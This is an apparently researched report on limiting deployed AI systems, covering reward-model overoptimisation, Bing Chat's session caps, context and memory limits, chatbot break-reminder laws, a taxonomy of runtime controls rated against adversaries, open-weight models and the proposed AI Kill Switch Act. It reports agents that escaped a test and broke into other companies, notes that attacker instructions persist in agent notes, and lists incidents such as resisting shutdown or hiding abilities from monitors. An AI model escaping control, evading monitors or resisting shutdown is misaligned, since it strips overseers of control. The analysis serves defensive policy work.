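The usual accuracy tests for reward models can miss the risk that best-of-n sampling will select bad outputs, because the selection depends heavily on the top of the ranking. With n = 64, about half of the chosen outputs come from the top 1%, so a reward model could rank the other 99% correctly and still lead to bad selections.

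Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models on real data, with 32 answers to each prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they found no clear decline up to n = 256 when the reward models were given both the question and the answer. When they withheld the question, one reward model did best at n = 4, and by n = 256 the share of correct answers was 6 percentage points lower.

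They also showed how to choose a cap on n. An operator checks whether the highest-scoring answers are correct on half of the data, picks the cap that would have worked best, and tests it on the other half. This method requires answers that someone can mark as right or wrong. It also can't justify an n larger than the number of answers tested, because a rare type of error may appear only in a larger sample. The results at n = 32 therefore give little assurance about best-of-10,000.

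Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons in the data, p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a prompt, and K the limit on KL divergence. They proved that:

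gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The part with K comes from a standard inequality, which limits the gain to K ÷ t + tσ² ÷ 2 for any positive t. Minimising this over t gives σ√(2K). The other part holds because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and a system has no information about the rest.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second quantity is log(6,001), or about 8.7 nats. Allowing more divergence than that can't raise the ceiling. Ten times as much data would raise the supported divergence to about 11 nats but increase the largest possible gain by only 12%. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences and much smaller models learned from them. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

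A developer could use this formula to decide when further optimisation is no longer worthwhile, although p is hard to estimate for a real model. The formula limits only the benefit of optimisation, so a model within its KL limit can still do worse than the original.

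## Limits on context, memory and session length

Limits on sampling and selection apply to one answer at a time, but a provider can also limit a whole conversation. In an early example from February 2023, Microsoft set a numerical limit on conversations with the new chatbot in its Bing search engine after the chatbot began to misbehave.

### Bing Chat's five-turn cap

Reporters began describing Bing Chat's angry and emotional replies little more than a week after it opened to early users. The chatbot told a user who turned out to be a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry", according to Prakash (2023). *Bing Unbound*, a DeepLearning.AI roundup, describes another conversation in which the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his spouse didn't love each other.

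In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions and suspected two causes. In a long session, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to copy the tone of the user's messages, so a heated conversation could produce heated replies.

On 17 February, Microsoft capped sessions at five turns and daily use at 50, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the context was cleared so the model could no longer read the earlier conversation. The cap worked even though people could start a new session immediately, because the trouble came from accumulated text, which the new session didn't contain. The cap also had little effect on most users. According to Microsoft's data, the vast majority found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations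 had 50 or more messages.

Some users still wanted longer chats, and Microsoft began raising the cap within days.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Later in February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi attributed the March increase to "steady progress" on quality (Digital Trends, 2023). By June, a session could last 30 turns, twice the length at which the trouble had started (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Microsoft was presumably relying on changes to the model by then. It had also begun testing a setting that let users choose the tone of replies, which addressed the second suspected cause. None of Microsoft's posts gives counts of bad replies before and after the cap, so there is no estimate of the cap's effect like those for lower speed limits.

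### What each limit takes away

Microsoft's cap ended each session and cleared what the model had read during it, but an operator can limit context, memory and session length separately. Suppose a company wants an agent to look for contradictions among 2,000 contracts of about 1,000 tokens each.

A context limit restricts how much the model can read at once. With a window of 100,000 tokens, the agent can compare at most 100 contracts directly. If it reads 2,000 contracts in 20 batches of 100, only about 5% of all possible pairs appear in the same batch, and the agent may miss a contradiction between contracts in different batches.

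A memory limit restricts what the system keeps between sessions, such as saved notes or a user profile. Without memory, the agent starts each session with no record of which contracts it has read or what it found in them.

A session limit caps the number of turns or hours in one session. If the agent reaches the limit before finishing, someone has to start another session. With good notes, the agent can then continue almost where it stopped, so a session limit without a memory limit mostly causes delay.

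### How accuracy and safeguards change with length

Long conversations remained a problem after Bing. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI didn't state how often this happened or after how many messages, so its account doesn't help in choosing a limit.

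Accuracy can also fall as the context grows. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) hid one fact in a long text and asked a question that shared few words with it, so that a model couldn't find the answer by matching words. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. All 13 had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, so the advertised window was a poor guide to how much text they could use well. Newer models may do better.

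The number of turns affects performance separately from the amount of text. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Combining the pieces in a single message removed most of the loss, so their wording was not the main cause. Performance dropped even with two turns, so a cap as strict as Bing's wouldn't have prevented the problem. A user would do better to gather the requirements into one message and start again.

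Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that including many examples in one prompt can weaken a model's refusals. They also found that shortening the context window would prevent this but deprive ordinary users of the benefits of long inputs.

### When earlier messages make a model safer

Deleting old messages can also remove evidence that a later request may be dangerous. Someone might write in one chat about wanting to hurt a colleague, then ask in another how to find out when a person leaves work. If the model has no access to the first chat, the second request looks harmless.

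OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", a form of memory made up of short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for the purpose writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It also trained ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up within a single conversation.

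OpenAI tested these changes on conversations written to be difficult. In long single conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, it rose by 39% and 52% respectively with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. If these are relative gains, a rise of 50% means the earlier rate was at most 67%, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. The rate was probably much higher in ordinary use, where conversations are usually easier.

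The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note could make the model respond too cautiously to someone who had done nothing to justify it. Still, the gains are evidence against using short sessions and no memory as a general safety measure. Bing's cap cleared the context after five turns, which would have removed most of the warning signs that ChatGPT now checks for.

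### How agents carry information past a limit

An agent can get round a context limit by keeping notes between sessions. In the contracts example, suppose it sets aside 5,000 tokens in each session for reading its earlier notes and 5,000 for writing new ones. The remaining 90,000 tokens hold 90 contracts, so it can process all 2,000 in 23 sessions. The summaries that McFadyen and colleagues used in their long runs work the same way.

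An agent can also save notes to a file or pass a summary to another agent. For a limit to cover the whole task, a deployer has to count tokens across all sessions and agents, as a total token budget does, and restrict each agent's access to files and other agents.

In September 2025 Anthropic tested these methods on its own search tasks. An agent performed 39% better when it could store notes in files and the software removed old tool results from its context than it did with neither. Removing old results alone improved performance by 29%. In another test, with 100 turns of web searching, removing old results cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. Anthropic sells these features, and outsiders can't repeat tests on its internal tasks. But if the results hold elsewhere, a shorter context can make an agent more capable, as long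 as the software removes the right text.

Summaries can also lose text that matters for safety. Suppose the company told its agent not to contact any suppliers, and each handover has a 95% chance of preserving that instruction. After the 22 handovers between 23 sessions, the chance that the agent still has it is:

0.95²² ≈ 32%

Halving the context window would more than double the number of handovers, because the notes would take up a larger share of each session. The company can avoid this loss by repeating its original instructions in every session or having software block messages to suppliers.

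A handover can pass on harmful text as easily as useful text, as happened in the three-agent test by Peters-Gill and colleagues. If an agent saves an attacker's instruction in its notes, clearing the context does not remove it, and later sessions may read it again. A deployer who clears the context after an attack therefore has to check the saved files too.

### Break reminders and time limits

Session limits can also protect the user from overuse. Several governments now regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or other character and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Most of their rules on session length require a message that the user may ignore.

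The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, requires an operator to send a reminder to users it knows are minors at least every three hours of continuing interaction. The reminder must tell them to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has since restated the requirement as existing law. New York also uses a three-hour interval, but the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires only a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. It covers adults too and doesn't mention breaks.

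China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants or education. Providers must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, according to a Japanese translation of the full text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). In that text, the reminder applies to everyone, and users who show signs of dependence get a separate warning. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead links the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence.

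The Chinese rules are stricter for minors. Providers must not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and must have a minors' mode with an option to limit time, although the rules don't set a number of hours. Providers must also let any user leave easily and must not prolong the conversation to keep them.

Companies have also set their own limits. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in 2025. Its later version for teenagers also lets them or their parents set "Quiet Hours", when ChatGPT is unavailable (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, introduced a daily cap for under-18s in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

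| Rule or product | Who it covers | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Users known to be minors | At least every 3 hours of continuing use | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| New York | All users | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every 3 hours of continuing use | Notice that the user is not communicating with a human |
| China | All users | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Reminder about time spent |
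| ChatGPT for Teens | Users under 18, or whom OpenAI suspects to be | After 90 minutes of use within 3 hours | Reminder to take a break |
| Character.AI, October to November 2025 | Users under 18 | After 2 hours in a day, reduced over the following weeks | Open-ended chat stops |

The way a rule counts time can matter as much as the number of hours. If a teenager chats for 80 minutes, stops for 10 and chats for another 80, ChatGPT's reminder is due 10 minutes into the second stretch, when total use reaches 90 minutes. Under a rule that requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use, the teenager might never see one, because each stretch lasts only 80 minutes. California's law doesn't define a continuing interaction, so it is unclear how long a break must be to restart its three-hour clock.

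Hours are also a poor measure of the problem OpenAI described, in which safeguards weaken as messages accumulate. Someone who sends one message a minute would reach 15 questions, the point at which Bing's trouble began, in 15 minutes, and would have sent 180 messages by the time a three-hour reminder appeared. A provider worried about the model's behaviour would do better to limit messages or tokens and use time limits only for overuse.

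### Whether the reminders work

Neither the laws nor the company announcements include data on whether reminders shorten sessions or reduce harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour after an update that also added break reminders. That figure covers only what the model writes, so it can't show whether anyone took a break. Drivers in the IIHS experiment with Tesla's Autopilot learned to satisfy its reminders without paying more attention to the road, which gives some reason to doubt that break reminders work.

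From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. Operators won't have to report how long people use the chatbots or what users do after a reminder, so the reports won't settle the question. China's rules may produce better data, because providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit a safety assessment that covers time spent on the service, among other things.

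The penalties differ too. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In serious cases, Chinese authorities can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. They can also order the provider to stop the service, which would be a much bigger threat to a large company than the fine.

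Character.AI's daily cap might have provided stronger evidence, because it stopped the chat instead of showing a reminder that users could dismiss. But the cap lasted less than four weeks, and the company kept lowering it. eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, confirms that from 25 November 2025 under-18s could no longer have open-ended conversations with the company's characters. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. It cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and didn't mention the limits on minors.

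A cap on one service also does not limit use of the others. A teenager who reaches a two-hour limit on each of three apps has spent six hours talking to chatbots. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues that blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parents can set one limit on a child's phone that covers every app, but this protects only children whose parents use the controls.

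Any limit for minors also requires the provider to know who is a minor. California's reminder applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives a company little reason to find out. OpenAI uses AI to estimate ages and applies its protections to anyone it suspects is under 18, whatever birth date they gave. If the system mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult will see some unnecessary reminders, but the same mistake on Character.AI would block them from all open-ended chat.

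## Who can enforce a limit, and against whom

Character.AI could end a teenager's chat after two hours because the company controlled the computers that ran the model. Nobody can enforce that limit on a person who runs a model at home. Most limits on AI systems likewise depend on who runs the model, so the same limit can be strict for one person and have no effect on another.

### Developer, provider, deployer and user

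Suppose an online shop builds a customer-service agent on Claude, which it rents through Google's cloud. Anthropic is the developer, Google is the provider, the shop is the deployer and its customers are the users.

| Position | Requests | Tools | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Sets limits only where it serves the model itself | Can train the model to decline some actions | Can train the model to refuse some requests |
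| Provider (Google) | Sets, sees and can lift the limit on each account | Sees the calls the model proposes, but usually doesn't carry them out | Can filter answers and keep logs |
| Deployer (the shop) | Can set a lower limit for each customer, but can't exceed the provider's | Chooses the tools, carries out the calls and can remove its own checks | Can add a filter, and adjust some of the provider's |
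| User (a customer) | Sees an error at the limit, and may open another account | Can approve or reject an action if the shop allows it | Sees the final answer, and can try other wordings |

The provider has the strongest control over requests, because they all pass through its computers. The deployer has most of the control over tools. Ansari compared May 2026 documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that only OpenAI offered a general sandbox for agents. The others mostly advised customers on building their own. If a shop gives its agent access to every customer's records, Anthropic and Google may be unable to tell that this was a mistake.

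Companies also differ in who can switch an output filter off. Anthropic applies its own filter on its servers, Amazon sells one that customers configure, and OpenAI offers a free checking service that runs only when customers call it. A law that required only "output filtering" would leave some deployers much freer than others.

### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms that work while a model is in use. Six monitor what happens, seven verify records or claims, and seven enforce limits. The readiness scale has the same four labels as Ansari's ratings of chip-level controls:

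| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | An academic idea with no working product | 1 |

The 15 include rate limits, action permissions, sandboxes and output filters. The top rating means only that the commercial foundation exists, so a regulator may be unable to rely on the mechanism. For example, Ansari counts reports of capability tests as currently deployable, although outsiders have to trust the company's account of its own results.

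### Ratings against different adversaries

A second set of ratings covers how well each mechanism would work against someone who wants to defeat it. That person may be a developer, a deployer, a user or a fine-tuner (someone who retrains the model), with low, medium or high capability, which gives 12 ratings for each mechanism and 240 in total. A deployer is anyone who runs the model for others or for themselves, so Google and the shop in the example are both deployers.

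Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user of low capability, six against one of medium capability, and three against one of high capability, such as an intelligence service. For deployers at the same three levels, the counts are nine, two and zero. A state that runs the model itself is the hardest case, with 17 mechanisms rated inadequate and three partial, because nearly all of them rely on the operator, who is here the adversary, to report honestly and leave the filters on.

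The ratings for three of the enforcement mechanisms show the same decline:

| Adversary | Rate limiting | Action permissions | Tool sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, low capability | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| User, medium | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| User, high | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Deployer, low | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Deployer, medium | Partial | Inadequate | Partial |
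| Deployer, high | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Fine-tuner, low | Not applicable | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuner, medium | Not applicable | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuner, high | Not applicable | Inadequate | Inadequate |

Rate limiting still gets a partial rating against a state because, Ansari argues, even a state would need a commercial platform to operate at large scale. That rating seems generous, since a government with enough chips of its own sends no requests to anyone else's platform and so isn't constrained by a rate limit.

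The ratings against fine-tuners err in the other direction, by understating how well some controls hold up. Retraining can remove a model's refusals, but it can't open a network connection blocked by a sandbox on someone else's computer. Ansari acknowledges that such outside controls can survive retraining but chose to give no credit for them. A fine-tuner who also runs the sandbox can remove it.

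Only two mechanisms are adequate against a deployer of medium capability, and both use cryptography. One proves which model ran inside a protected area of a chip. The other signs each tool call, which exposes any later change to the record. Both could give an inspector evidence of what a model did, but neither stops the model from acting.

### How reliable the ratings are

The ratings are one author's judgements from documents and published research, and "adequate" does not correspond to any measured attack success rate. A second rater checked the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously. Ansari reports a weighted agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score falls to 0.53 without partial credit for near misses, and changing a single rating would move the weighted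 score by about 0.13.

Nobody rated the entries in the adversary matrix a second time, and one looks wrong, as the paper partly concedes. The matrix rates reports of capability tests as adequate against the most capable fine-tuners, who could choose not to run the tests. The evidence about products is thin in places because it comes from keyword searches of the documentation, including an Amazon manual of about 4,800 pages. The finding about states is more reliable than most of the individual ratings because it follows from who controls the computers.

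### What downloadable models change

If the shop downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it becomes the provider as well as the deployer. It can remove every limit in the first table except those the developer trained into the weights, and further training can weaken those too. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can only warn people who have downloaded the model, whereas it could withdraw a hosted one.

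A developer can still weaken a model before releasing it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it. Even so, AISI found that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. The two findings are compatible because attacking a network also takes skills other than writing exploits, but the reduction did not keep the model below the level that closed models had reached in June.

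For now, the new model's size makes it hard to run at home. It builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Many people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, which can set its own limits. But they can choose a host with looser limits or rent chips and run the model themselves.

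### How far open models lag, and what the lag buys

A limit enforced only on hosted models blocks only what open-weight models can't yet do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each open one. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337 on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so a person whom Anthropic bans from it can still use an open model that scores 31 points lower.

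The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The AISI result suggests a slightly shorter gap on AISI's own tests, about five months from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the release of Kimi's weights in November.

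AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of when an ability will be available without the closed developers' protections. How useful that notice is depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose software companies use a new hosted model to find flaws in their products, and need four months to write and deliver fixes. If open models catch up after six months, the companies finish with two months to spare, but if open models catch up after three, attackers have a month to exploit the flaws. Giving defenders early access to an unreleased model would lengthen the notice without slowing anyone else's research.

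Publishing a fix can help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes but not yet shipped them to users. A few months' lead is therefore worth much less to a company that publishes its fixes long before customers receive them.

### Who can order a limit

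Companies as well as governments can impose limits. Ansari also rates how useful each of the 20 mechanisms would be to different authorities. Cloud platforms could use ten as main tools, national regulators seven, countries acting together five, and companies making voluntary commitments one. Rate limits are a main tool for both platforms and regulators. Action permissions and sandboxes are a main tool only for platforms, because they need detailed settings for each agent, which a law or treaty can't easily specify.

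The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the US government an emergency power over commercial AI systems. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins at other companies, which DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes as a "wake-up call". The bill would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and only to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year.

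These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Serious incidents include:

- interference by the system with a lawful instruction to shut it down
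- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Ted Lieu's office (2026), in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, says the bill creates a power to order a slowdown or a shutdown. Under the bill's text, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a model, but slowing a model down is not on the list of actions that an order "may include". The power to order a slowdown probably exists, because "may" leaves room for unlisted actions and a shutdown would often be out of proportion, but a company could still dispute it in court.

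The bill's definition of an incident leaves a larger gap, because it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. The Secretary also could not issue an order against a model that merely looked dangerous, because an order requires an incident to have already happened.

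After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check, for example by inspecting the site. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. An order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and a foreign state running its own model could ignore the order.

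### Who can check a limit

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), implements a voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

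An auditor with access to a provider's systems could see things a customer can't, such as whether staff accounts are exempt from a rate limit or whether a sandbox has an open network connection. But the companies will pay their own auditors, and an auditor can only report a missing limit, while the bill would let the Secretary order one.

Ansari finds that voluntary commitments can't support three of the cryptographic mechanisms because a company can't credibly certify itself, but accepts that independent auditors could change this. Whether the accord's auditors will be independent enough depends on who chooses them and whether they can publish what they find.

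### Objections about privacy

A regulator that monitors individual requests could learn what people ask about their health, work or politics. Ansari considers such monitoring closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and says it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful.

Limits differ in how much they reveal about how a system is used. A rate limit requires an account and a count of requests, but not their text. A permission check or sandbox can run on the deployer's own computers without sending data to anyone else. An output filter has to process the answers, but it doesn't have to store them. In practice, providers already keep a good deal of data. OpenAI stores logs of prompts and responses for 30 days by default, and Google may keep suspicious-looking prompts for 90 days. Some customers can get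 approval for shorter storage or none.

The reply is weaker where people use many accounts to avoid a limit, because the provider then needs identity checks and records of behaviour to link the accounts. Protected areas on chips could help by proving that a permitted model answered a request, without revealing the request itself. Chips with these areas exist, but in May 2026 none of the four companies offered such proof through its ordinary model service.

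### Objections about abuse of power

Anyone who can slow down an AI system for safety reasons can also do it to punish a critic or help a competitor. The Kill Switch Act would let one official decide that an incident had occurred. Its definition of a loss of control covers any unintended goal pursued outside testing, which a hostile official could read broadly. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail.

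The bill would require the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and to report each order to Congress. The company could challenge an order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. These safeguards mostly apply after an order has been issued. Making each order expire automatically after a short period, unless a judge extended it, would protect companies better and still allow a fast response.

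The problem remains if the power stays with companies. Anthropic can already throttle, suspend or end a customer's access for breaking its usage policy, and Ansari found no appeal process in the company's public documents. The bill would not help these customers either, because only the company that receives an order could challenge it.

People who run open-weight models themselves, including criminals, can avoid control by both providers and officials. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of these models. A hospital that runs its own model doesn't have to send patients' records to a provider or worry that an official will switch the model off.
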